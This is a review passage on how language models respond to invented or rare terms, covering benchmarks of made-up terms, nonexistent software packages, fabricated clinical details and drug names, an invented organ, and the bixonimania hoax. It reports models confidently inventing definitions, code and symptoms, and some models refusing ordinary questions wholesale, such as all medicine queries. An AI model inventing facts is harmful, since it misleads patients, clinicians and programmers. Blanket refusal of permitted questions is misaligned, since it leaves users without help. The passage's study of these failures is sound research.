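A lookup also needs its own way to abstain. Wang and colleagues tried two searches on HPO terms with one mistyped letter. A strict search that required every word to match found the right code 1.5% of the time, while a loose search that accepted any matching word found it 45% of the time. But a loose search can also return its best partial match for a term the catalogue does not contain, and without a threshold for rejecting weak matches, that code looks the same as a correct one.

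## Large-scale tests with terms that do not exist

To grade an answer about a real drug or code, an evaluator has to know the right answer. A made-up term has no right definition, so the evaluator only has to check whether the model abstains. This makes it practical to test tens of thousands of terms. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 technical terms and names. They tested six models on all of them and 17 other models on smaller sets.

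### Building terms from pieces of real ones

About 37,000 of the items are technical terms, and more than 30,000 of these come from medical vocabulary. The other 25,510 items are names of things such as conferences, elections and books.

A program makes each term by first joining the front of one real word to the end of another. It cuts the words at common prefixes and suffixes so that the result looks natural. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". The program then replaces half of the words in a real term with other real or blended words, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The medical terms include "hemophilia lymphoma", "levamisole dermatitis" and the single word "Clutterine". The program makes names by joining a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a distinctive word from another name, such as "Wagner".

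The program checks that a term does not exist by searching for it in a version of Dolma with 3.4 billion documents. It tries four capitalization patterns and discards the term if any of them matches exactly. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. A term missing from Dolma could still exist, because the collection ends in 2023 and the search misses other wordings. Jung and Gonen therefore ran two more checks on 2,260 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to Google Search, classified 104 of them as real, and 156 had a reworded form in Dolma. Leaving out either group barely changed the results.

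Some of the terms make sense even though nobody uses them. Levamisole is a real drug against parasitic worms, so a reader could take "levamisole dermatitis" to be a skin inflammation that it causes. A reply that breaks such a term into parts and guesses its meaning therefore counts as an abstention if it makes the uncertainty clear enough. Most replies about invented drug names with real endings did not include a guess labelled as uncertain.

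Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as the judge of whether each reply abstained. On 120 replies that four people had labelled, it agreed with the others at least as well as a single annotator did. The measure is the hallucination rate,

$$\mathrm{HR}=\frac{\text{number of replies that do not abstain}}{\text{number of replies}}.$$

### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

On average, the six models hallucinated more often when a question presupposed that the term existed. The hallucination rate was 33.4% for questions about meaning, such as "What does 'Clutterine' mean?", and 16.2% for direct questions about existence, such as "Does the term 'Clutterine' exist?" Gemma 3 12B raised both averages, with rates of 87% and 46%, but the gap remains without it, at about 23% and 10%.

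Presupposition is probably not the whole explanation. Asking when or where a term originated also assumes it exists, yet the average hallucination rates were lower than for meaning, at about 22% and 29%. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on only 1.4% of questions about dates, compared with 10% of direct questions about existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that asking for a date or place restricts what the model can say, while a question about meaning has many plausible answers. Their scoring may also hide some errors, because one kind of reply they class as abstention declines to give a date but still treats the term as real.

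The models' better results on direct questions suggest that they have some information about which terms are real but do not use it when asked for a definition. Similarly, in the brand-name tests, models that could match two names for a drug did not always use the match. But a question such as "Is this a real term?" also hints that the term may be fake, which could make a model reject more terms of every kind, including rare real ones. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to compare how often models reject made-up terms and rare real ones under each wording.

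Hallucination rates also varied with the kind of term. When asked what a term meant, the six models hallucinated an average of 47% of the time for made-up disease names and 22% for single-word inventions such as "Clutterine". The disease names often combine real medical words in new ways, so a model has more to build a definition from. Across all kinds of term, the models hallucinated slightly more often for invented terms that resembled the real ones they were based on (a correlation of 0.21).

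### Newer, larger and specialised models

The table shows hallucination rates on a sample of 1,060 made-up medical, scientific and legal terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
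| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, rarely said that made-up terms exist, but it defined 41.6% of them when asked for a meaning. For made-up names, it said that 9.0% exist and gave a meaning for 30.8%. It did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four questions.

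Larger models were not consistently better either. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate for questions about meaning fell from 23% with 1.7 billion parameters to 8% with 14 billion, then rose to 14% with 32 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a rate of 51%, about twice that of the 8-billion version.

The Llama comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the larger model also comes from the later 3.3 release. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an older test, included both releases at 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 accepted 24% of nonexistent names and Llama 3.3 accepted 41%. The way a developer trains a model can therefore greatly change how often it accepts such names, even at the same size.

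The models that reason before answering had high rates, but Jung and Gonen did not compare the same model with and without reasoning. When they let GPT-OSS 20B reason more, its rate for questions about meaning fell from 55% to 41%. These figures exclude unfinished replies, and with more reasoning the model finished only 80% of its replies about meaning and 25% of those about place, so the improvement is uncertain.

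Medical training reduced hallucination in one model and increased it in another. Averaged over the four questions, MedGemma 4B hallucinated on 47% of made-up medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B, however, hallucinated on 76%, compared with 67% for the Mistral model it was built from. A Mistral model trained on legal text had a rate of 90% on legal terms, against 64% without that training. Meditron also accepted invented drug names more often after its medical training. MedGemma shows that this increase is avoidable, although its rate is still far too high for a pharmacist to rely on it.

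### Abstaining on real terms as well

A model that always replies "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero, so Jung and Gonen also asked models about common real terms and names, which appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained much more often on nonexistent terms than on real ones. But the three that abstained most on nonexistent terms, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones. Some of their good results therefore come from abstaining more often in general.

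Bang and colleagues made up 2,000 medicine names by swapping words between entries in a list of 250,000 real medicines, and did the same for animals, plants and bacteria. They also asked 5,000 short questions with answers in Wikipedia. The 13 models they tested date from 2024, so the figures in the table are now mainly useful for showing the trade-off.

| Model | Accepted made-up medicines | Accepted made-up bacteria | Declined Wikipedia questions | Answered Wikipedia questions correctly |
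|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 35% | 83% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9% | 12% | 57% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11% | 94% | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 91% | 4% | 53% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96% | 98% | 1% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 90% | 19% | 26% |

Gemma's perfect score on medicines doesn't show that it can recognise invented ones, because it declined to discuss any medicine, real or not. Most of the other models were also more careful with medicines than with bacteria. Developers may have trained them to be cautious about medical advice, which would make them accept fewer drug names without making them better at recognising which are real.

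Llama 3.1 8B accepted few made-up medicines, but it also declined 83% of questions about real subjects. Bang and colleagues call these false refusals because Wikipedia was probably in the training text. That label is too harsh in some cases, because the model was wrong 48% of the time when it did answer, so it probably did not know the answers to many of the questions it declined.

### From nonexistent terms to rare ones

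Most people who ask a model about an obscure term have come across a real one. Jung and Gonen argue that nonexistent terms can stand in for rare ones, which are hard to test because few sources confirm what they mean. They collected real terms and names that appear no more than 15 times in Dolma and asked eight models the same four questions about them. They separated the results for terms and names, which gave 64 abstention rates to compare.

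The rate for nonexistent items had a correlation of 0.777 with the rate for rare items and 0.306 with the rate for common items. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with the rate for nonexistent items accounts for about 60% of the variation in the rate for rare items and 9% of the variation in the rate for common items.

The models also worded their abstentions similarly for nonexistent and rare items. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five kinds, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a misspelling and asking for context. They calculated what share of the abstentions would have to change kind for two groups to have the same mix. The median across models was 9% between nonexistent and rare items, but 43% between nonexistent and common ones. With common items, the models more often accepted that the item existed and declined only to give a date or place,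 sometimes because the item had none.

These results support using made-up terms to predict which models and questions will produce more abstentions on rare terms. They do not show that models abstain equally often on both kinds of term. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of made-up terms but on only 60%, 40% and 20% of rare ones. The correlation would be 1, even though every model abstains 30 percentage points less often on the rare terms. The 64 rates also come from only eight models, so they are not 64 independent data points.

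A correlation between averages also does not show that a model handles any particular rare term properly. Abstaining is always right for a made-up term, but not always for a real one such as tiopronin. A model that says it does not recognise tiopronin may have learned nothing about the drug, or it may have failed to recall what it learned, as Calderon and colleagues found with rare facts. If the model does answer, it may be correct. Jung and Gonen recorded how often models abstained on rare terms, but not how often their answers were right.

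Only one of the eight models, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma. A term that is rare in Dolma may be more common in the other models' training text. To find out whether abstention on rare terms is justified, an experimenter would need the training text and a checked answer for each term, and would have to test whether the model can produce the answer with a hint.

### Nonexistent software packages

Programmers face a similar problem with packages, ready-made code that they download by name from a public registry. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can register the name and publish harmful code under it. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests designed to be impossible to fulfil as written. Some were for something that contradicts a mathematical result, and others named a plausible package or feature that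 does not exist, such as the JavaScript package "dotenv-vault-lite".

The models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Most of the remaining replies avoided the problem, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. Larger models did much better on theoretically impossible tasks but improved less on nonexistent names.

| Model size | Theoretically impossible tasks | Nonexistent packages and features | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
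|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The difference makes sense because textbooks explain why certain algorithms cannot exist, and a larger model can learn more of those explanations. Hardly any text mentions that a particular package name is unused. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, invented instructions for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

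MiniMax-M3 was an exception, with a rate of 31% on nonexistent packages and features. It reasons at great length and sometimes used up its whole output limit without answering, including on 8 of 91 tasks that were possible.

Dasu and colleagues found only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 replies to the possible tasks, so the models did not achieve their results by refusing everything. Their selectivity looks better than that in PhantomBench, but many of the possible tasks probably involve well-known packages. The test does not show how often models would reject a real package that few people use.

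Models usually caught names that looked wrong. They accepted a misspelled real package 14% of the time and a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package 94% of the time. The phrasing of the request may also matter. Requests for an example "for our internal docs" produced unfounded code in 64% of cases, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. Each task was phrased only one way, so differences between the tasks could explain part of this gap.

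### Warnings next to false claims

A model can express doubt and still make something up. In 19% of the hallucinations in the coding test, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the unfounded code anyway. Another 66% were confident, with no warning. The three models that hallucinated least included a warning in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. These shares are approximate because the automatic judge and a human agreed on the type of hallucination only 67% of the time.

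Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice suspicious requests before they learn to refuse them. If so, a developer could stop a model from writing code whenever its reply expresses doubt about the request.

The two tests score such replies differently. Dasu and colleagues count a warning followed by invented code as a hallucination, while PhantomBench can count a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty. A model could therefore look more cautious on PhantomBench even if it gives users just as much false information.

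Even a clear abstention can contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that had abstained and found specific claims about related subjects in 23. They checked these claims on the web and found false ones in 11 replies, or 17.2% of the 64. Asked about the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that the event was not widely known, but then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that never happened. The sample is small, and the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. A pharmacist who reads that a drug name is unknown but resembles another medicine should still check the reply's claims about that medicine.

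### When web search helps

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often abstain on nonexistent terms when they search, probably because the search finds nothing, but they did not measure the effect. They describe three cases in which search is less useful. A search for a rare real term may return a few pages, but the model can still misinterpret them because it learned so little about the term in training. In languages other than English, a search may find too little about real terms and make the model abstain too often. Some organisations, such as hospitals and security agencies, may not allow a model to search, for privacy or safety reasons.

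Search can also make a model less likely to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Access to a search tool, which covered Wikipedia by default, raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 56% to 69%. But abstention on questions with a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, fell from 70% to 61%. Much of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 83% to 34%. The average for the other eight fell from about 68% to 64%, though two of them abstained slightly more often.

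Unlike Clutterine, tigers are real, but the study still shows what kind of evidence a model needs to find. When all the relevant evidence in the search results indicated that a question had no answer, six models abstained 89–99% of the time. When it all seemed to support an answer, they abstained only 16–20% of the time. For unanswerable questions, documents indicating that there was no answer made up 13–22% of the results. People rarely write a page to say that a drug does not exist, so a model usually has to infer this from a lack of matches, which a loose search hides by returning partial matches.

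Telling the models that they could abstain raised abstention across all the unanswerable questions from 50% to 60% and lowered accuracy on the answerable ones by 1.5 points. When Xie and colleagues instead added ten documents per question stating that the question had no answer, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search seldom ranked the new documents highly.

A made-up term can also appear on the web. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes bixonimania, an invented condition that supposedly causes sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini blamed it on blue light. Some chatbots brought it up when users described symptoms without naming it. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia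 page, so a search today could reveal the hoax, but a newly planted term would have no such page.

For software, a program can check whether a package name is in the registry, as Dasu and colleagues recommend. If the name is missing, nobody can install a package under that name from there. If it is listed, the package may still be unrelated to the task. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended pywfm for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that records electrical signals, but pywfm is a machine-learning tool from 2015.

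## Invented terms inside clinical notes and exam questions

A question such as "What does 'Clutterine' mean?" draws attention to the unknown term, but in practice such a term often appears in a task about something else. A doctor might paste in a note that mentions a raised "serum neurostatin", a blood test that does not exist, and ask what to do next. The doctor has not asked what the test measures, so a model can use the result in its advice without having to define the test.

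### One fabricated detail per patient

For *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 vignettes (short accounts of imaginary patients), and physicians checked them. Each contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Besides serum neurostatin, HealthDay (2025) mentions a "cardiac spiral sign" and a "renal stormblood rebound echo".

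Six models produced 5,400 replies to the vignettes under three conditions: their usual settings, a caution added to the prompt, and a temperature of zero. A reply counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail. Without the caution, the models did so in 50% to 82% of cases.

The caution was an instruction to rely on clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating. It lowered the average rate at which the models elaborated on invented details from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, still elaborated on 23% of them, down from 53%.

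Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, so random sampling does not explain the elaborations. The models elaborated slightly more often on short vignettes than on long ones, although both versions had the same medical content.

The scoring counted a reply as a success if it ignored serum neurostatin and discussed the rest of the case, even if it never told the doctor that the test was unfamiliar. Because every vignette contained something invented, the results also do not show how much of the caution's benefit came from models distinguishing invented terms from real ones, or how many real but rare tests the cautioned models would have doubted.

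According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers hope that hospitals and regulators will use invented terms to test a system before doctors rely on it. The test would be easy to set up, since a hospital can make up its own terms. It would be more informative if half of the notes contained a real rare term instead.

### Buried in a question or asked about directly

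In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) compared questions about something invented with questions that included an invented detail. Of their 100 orthodontics questions, 20 were of the first kind. Another 25 were realistic clinical questions of the second kind, which might, for example, name a nonexistent bracket system among real ones. Five models answered in May and June 2026 without web search: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3.

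The two orthodontists called a reply clinically consequential if acting on it could change a patient's treatment.

| Questions | Replies | Clinically consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing invented | 275 | 1.8% |
| Invented detail buried in the question | 125 | 24.8% |
| Invented thing as the subject | 100 | 29.0% |

Burying the invention seems to have made little difference, but the scoring rules weaken the comparison. A reply that elaborated on an invented protocol or concept could count as clinically consequential, while one that elaborated on an invented device, citation or person normally could not. Of the 31 consequential replies to buried inventions, 28 came from eight questions on skull measurements and the mechanics of moving teeth, where six of the inventions were protocols, concepts or equations. A different mix of inventions could have made the 24.8% much higher or lower. The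 rules also partly explain the 1.8%, since a reply could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained an invention.

The five models tended to fail on the same questions, and their overall rates of consequential replies were similar, from 10% to 16%. If this holds more widely, the choice of invented term can affect a test's result at least as much as the choice of model.

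Allaf and Ozcan also had a program search the replies for 36 patterns of hedging. On the 45 questions with an invention, Claude Opus 4.5 hedged 42% of the time and Llama 3.3 9%. Across all five models, 175 of 225 replies contained none of the patterns, though some of these may have rejected the invention in words the list missed. The study cannot show whether hedged replies gave safer advice, because a reply counted as describing a fabricated protocol only if it had no hedge.

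In the orthodontic test, 90% of replies contained a hallucination, usually a citation that the program could not verify, but only 13% were clinically consequential. The rates that Omar and colleagues report similarly combine errors of different severity, since they count any elaboration on serum neurostatin, whether it is a harmless definition or advice to treat the patient for it.

### Syndromes named after people

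Some of the diseases Omar and colleagues invented are eponyms, such as Casper-Lew Syndrome and Helkand Disease. In responses quoted by HealthDay, models described Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches, and Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder with diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

These details cannot have come from the names. An invented drug name with a real ending gives a model a clue to the drug's class, and even "serum neurostatin" suggests a substance in the blood related to nerves, but "Casper-Lew Syndrome" reveals only that it is supposed to be a syndrome. Even for a real eponym of this form, a model can answer only from memory or the surrounding text. Eponyms should therefore be an easy case for abstention, because a model that remembers nothing about the name cannot work out its meaning from its parts.

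The model may have taken the details from the vignette. Fever, a stiff neck and headache are classic symptoms of meningitis, and a model that had just read about a patient with these symptoms could have turned them into a definition. An experimenter could check this by putting the same invented name into notes about different patients. If the model described Casper-Lew Syndrome as a bowel disease when the patient had diarrhoea, it would be basing its definition on the patient's symptoms.

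Both descriptions call the disease rare, which is a sensible guess because a disease that hardly appears in the training text usually is rare. But the guess presents a gap in the model's knowledge as a fact about the disease. It may even make the description more believable to a doctor who has never heard of Casper-Lew Syndrome, because she wouldn't expect to have heard of a rare disease.

Real eponyms vary in how much they reveal about the disease. *The use of eponyms in medical case reports* lists Heymann nephritis, Devic's opticomyelitis and Adams–Stokes disease among its examples. "Nephritis" means inflammation of the kidney, and "opticomyelitis" points to the optic nerve and spinal cord, so a model could say something true about either disease without having learned anything about Heymann or Devic. A test of memory would need names like Adams–Stokes disease, which contains no such clue.

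Many eponyms are also obscure. *De-identification of primary care electronic medical records free-text data in Ontario, Canada* describes software that removes people's names from patient records. The software could mistake the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a patient's name, so the developers gave it a list of eponyms to leave alone. A family doctor picked the 600 most commonly used from a list of more than 6,000. Many of the remaining nine-tenths are probably rare.

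There is little direct evidence on how models handle real eponyms. Gemini and Gemini Advanced each listed "Wegner's granulomatosis" as a possible diagnosis in *Comparative Study to Evaluate the Accuracy of Differential Diagnosis Lists*, a 2024 test of Google's chatbots. The correct spelling is Wegener's, and the disease is now called granulomatosis with polyangiitis. One misspelling per model is weak evidence, especially since people make the same mistake, and the study did not measure how confident the models were in the name.

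Diseases with two names would allow a better test. An experimenter could ask the same question about Wegener's granulomatosis and granulomatosis with polyangiitis, as Gallifant and colleagues did with brand and generic drug names, and record the model's confidence for each name. The new name describes inflamed blood vessels and the old one includes a surname, so such pairs would show how much a model relies on the descriptive parts of a name. Pairs in which the eponym is the rarer name would show whether the model is less confident when the name is less familiar but the disease is the same.

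### Nonsense words in place of treatments

Researchers have invented treatments as well as diseases. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can recognise fabricated medications. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave models fabricated evidence along with the fabricated name. Their nonsense words later became the first part of invented drug names such as dimicillin.

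The group started from 203 questions based on reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of clinical trials. Each question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with reports of the relevant trials, about two on average. The group used GPT-5-mini to replace the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports with one of four substitutes:

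| Substitute | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nonsense word | blirbex, blazik |
| Another real treatment | penicillin, insulin |
| Everyday object | bowling ball, SIM card |
| Poison or illegal drug | mustard gas, heroin |

Everything else, including the trial results, stayed the same. Nine models then answered "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". The test included only questions on which experts considered the real evidence sufficient, so "uncertain" was never the expert answer.

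The models chose "uncertain" more often for the substitutes when they saw only the question than when they also saw the trial reports. This suggests that they could sometimes tell something was wrong. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, whatever the treatment was called.

Prompting the models to be sceptical made them answer "uncertain" more often, but did little to help them distinguish the substitutes from the real treatments. Even with this prompt, replacing a real treatment with a substitute raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" by less than 13 percentage points. Telling the models to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer had no effect. Larger models, models that reason before answering and the medically trained HuatuoGPT-o1-7B were no more sensitive to the substitutes than the other models.

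Mo and colleagues also measured the probability of each of the four answers before the model wrote anything. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct spread its probability over several answers without the trials. With the trials, it put nearly all the probability on one answer and almost none on "uncertain", and the distribution looked much the same for blirbex as for the real treatment. The other models showed the same trend.

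For the nonsense words, this certainty is largely justified. If two trials report that blirbex lowers blood pressure more than a placebo, a careful reader who has never heard of blirbex would still answer "lower". A drug newer than the model's training text would look just as unfamiliar, and a model that refused to interpret its trial results would be useless. But the reader would also say that she does not know what blirbex is. The models could have said the same in their free-form replies, but the group found that the models rarely expressed any doubt.

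The four probabilities measure a model's confidence in the comparison between two treatments, not its familiarity with the term blirbex. They could stay high even if the model had correctly registered blirbex as unknown, so they cannot show whether it had.

Bowling balls and mustard gas are familiar to the models, so these examples test something other than whether a model recognizes an unknown term. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the reasoning that the models wrote before answering, and agreed with human labels in 90% of 70 cases. Even without the trials, explicit recognition that a treatment was implausible usually appeared in less than 20% of the replies, whatever the kind of substitute. With the trials, it almost disappeared, and the reasoning showed no awareness of a problem in up to 80% of the replies about poisons and illegal drugs.

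The models' replies varied. One model questioned an article's reliability because cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment. Another guessed that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. A third calculated the difference between the patients who received a ladder and those who did not. The SIM card reply is the most relevant to unfamiliar terms, because the model made up a meaning that fit the sentence, much as models gave symptoms to the invented syndromes.

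The group then tracked how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represented one word, "toaster", as it recurred in the text. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish treatments from everyday objects. After about six mentions in the altered trial reports, it classified "toaster" as a treatment. This did not happen when the researchers scattered the word through random sentences from other trials, so medical wording alone was not enough. The result covers only one word and one model, but it suggests that a consistent text can override what a model knows about a term, and a nonsense word would have no earlier meaning to override.

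Two remedies helped slightly. In one, a second model flagged implausible evidence in advance. In the other, the model answered from memory and then saw its answer next to the trials. With either remedy, the models noticed more problems in their reasoning and chose "uncertain" a little more often, but they still tended to follow the altered trials.

### Exam questions about an organ that does not exist

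An exam question offers less evidence than a trial report, but its wording and answer options can still reveal the answer. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* using an invented organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option exam questions from it, 488 in total. The models also translated the questions into French.

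Fourteen models answered 63.8% of the questions correctly on average without having seen the textbooks. Two physicians, who had not seen them either, each got 27% on 100 of the English questions, about what guessing would give, so their medical training apparently didn't help with the invented terminology. They still rated the quality of the questions 6.9 out of 7.

The models cannot have memorized facts about the Glianorex, so their advantage must have come from the questions. To find out which part of the questions helped, the group gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the answer options.

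| What DeepSeek-V3 received | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Question and options, with step-by-step reasoning | 71.7% | 68.9% |
| Options only | 45.7% | 47.3% |
| Options only, with step-by-step reasoning | 47.3% | 43.8% |

The options alone raised the model's score from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to about 46%, which is nearly half of its full advantage over guessing. The options that DeepSeek-V3 chose were not noticeably longer or shorter than the ones it rejected, and the group had shuffled their order, so the model was probably using subtler clues. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 preferred options that were highly specific or looked like an exam writer's work. It also reasoned from real medicine, for example by assuming that an autoimmune disease of the Glianorex would share the kinds of genetic risk factors seen in known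 autoimmune diseases.

The gap between models and physicians probably exaggerates how well models could do on questions written by people. Language models wrote both the right and wrong answers, and another language model may be good at telling them apart. GPT-4 Turbo took a test that it had partly written. Using two models to write the questions makes the result less likely to depend on one model's habits, but doesn't make it less likely to depend on habits that models share. Two physicians and 100 questions are also a small sample, although the physicians' scores would have to be far off to close a gap of 37 points.

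The evaluation compared the probabilities of the four options, so the models could not abstain, and choosing the likeliest option was the best they could do. A high score on this test is therefore not a hallucination in itself, but it undermines the use of a right answer as proof that a model knows a term. A model that was 64% confident in each answer would even have an expected calibration error close to zero, although it knew nothing about the organ.

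Part of a model's score on real medical exams may also come from pattern recognition. Across the models, scores on the English Glianorex questions correlated at about 0.77 with scores on MedQA. Griot and colleagues suggest that better pattern recognition explains some of the progress on medical exams, though more capable models would probably do better on both tests anyway. Two models with medical training, much of it on exam questions, beat the general model they were compared with in English but not in French. If their medical reasoning had improved in general, they would probably have done at least somewhat better in both languages.

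DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified a term as invented. In one explanation, it labeled "Glianorex degeneration" a fictional condition and turned to general medical principles to infer the answer. In another, it stated as fact that an imaginary scan, "Glianorex Imagery Sonography", was the most specific test for a disease of the organ. A reader who saw only the chosen letter could not tell the two cases apart.

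MetaMedQA, a benchmark described in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025), gives models a way to abstain and tests whether they recognise questions that they cannot answer. Griot and colleagues report that models struggled to identify when none of the options was correct or when the question lacked necessary information. Similarly, the models tested by Tahermazandarani and colleagues seldom chose an option stating that the information was insufficient. An option to abstain makes the right response possible, but a model must still choose it over a plausible-looking answer.

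### A fake disease with published papers

All these tests relied on the invented terms being absent from the training text. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team instead invented an eyelid disease, bixonimania, and put it on the web to see whether it would turn up in chatbots' answers.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. (Preprints are research papers that other scientists have not reviewed.) The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". At least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. The authors thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab and credited the Galactic Triad with funding.

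Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described red eyelids, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A real but very rare disease would probably have come up at the same point. Bixonimania's low ranking reflected how few pages mentioned it or how well it fitted the symptoms, and neither distinguishes a hoax from an obscure disease.

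Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text from the web enters a model through training, but live search is at least as likely an explanation for the early replies. Microsoft's Copilot was describing the disease by April 2024. It is connected to the Bing search engine, and a few weeks is a short time to train a new model on new pages. If Copilot found the reports about the disease through search, it was in much the same position as a model that reads trial reports about blirbex, except that the reports about the disease contained a plain statement that they were invented.

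Some researchers made the same mistake. A peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition of the skin around the eyes. The preprint server has since removed both papers, but the citation gave the name a more respectable source than the team planned. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

A model trained on these pages has seen the name bixonimania, though rarely, and has seen it alongside symptoms, a supposed cause and citations, as it would the name of a real disease. A confidence signal based on familiarity could therefore rise for bixonimania even if the signal worked perfectly. To answer well, the model must also have learned that the disease is a hoax and recall this when a user mentions sore eyes. The accurate reply is then that bixonimania is an invented condition, not that the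 model does not recognise the name.

The invented terms Casper-Lew Syndrome, serum neurostatin and the Glianorex also appear in published papers or news reports, usually with an explanation that they are fake. A future model may reject them only because those explanations were in its training data, so anyone testing how it handles unfamiliar terms will have to invent new ones.

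## Signals of recognition inside the model

When a model describes dimicillin as a penicillin without hedging, its activations may look the same as they do for a familiar drug, or they may mark the name as unfamiliar even though the reply doesn't show it. A developer could use that signal if it exists, but would otherwise have to create one.

### How pieces become a word

In each layer of a language model, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the activation at each token separately. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2 combines the pieces of a word at the position of its last piece. In the first two or three layers, attention gathers information from the earlier pieces. The feed-forward networks then add something close to a representation of the whole word.

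To test whether the activation at a word's last piece represented the whole word, the group inserted it into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's activation produced the full word. The model may not have stored these words as units, although the test could also have missed some that it did store.

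The group also trained a classifier to tell 10,000 real words from nonsense made by shuffling their pieces. It used the activation at the last piece and was right 89% of the time in the best layer. Its mistakes included classing the uncommon words "Unitarianism" and "killy" as nonsense and the invented "quadruropic" as a word.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found another trace of this process. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to identify the current token and its neighbours. Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into the tokens n, ort, he and astern. At the last token of such a word, or of a name like Star Wars, the probes' ability to identify the tokens drops quickly, as if the model had replaced the spelling with the meaning. The main test used only names that the model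 could answer questions about correctly, so it is unclear whether the effect is weaker for a term like Clutterine.

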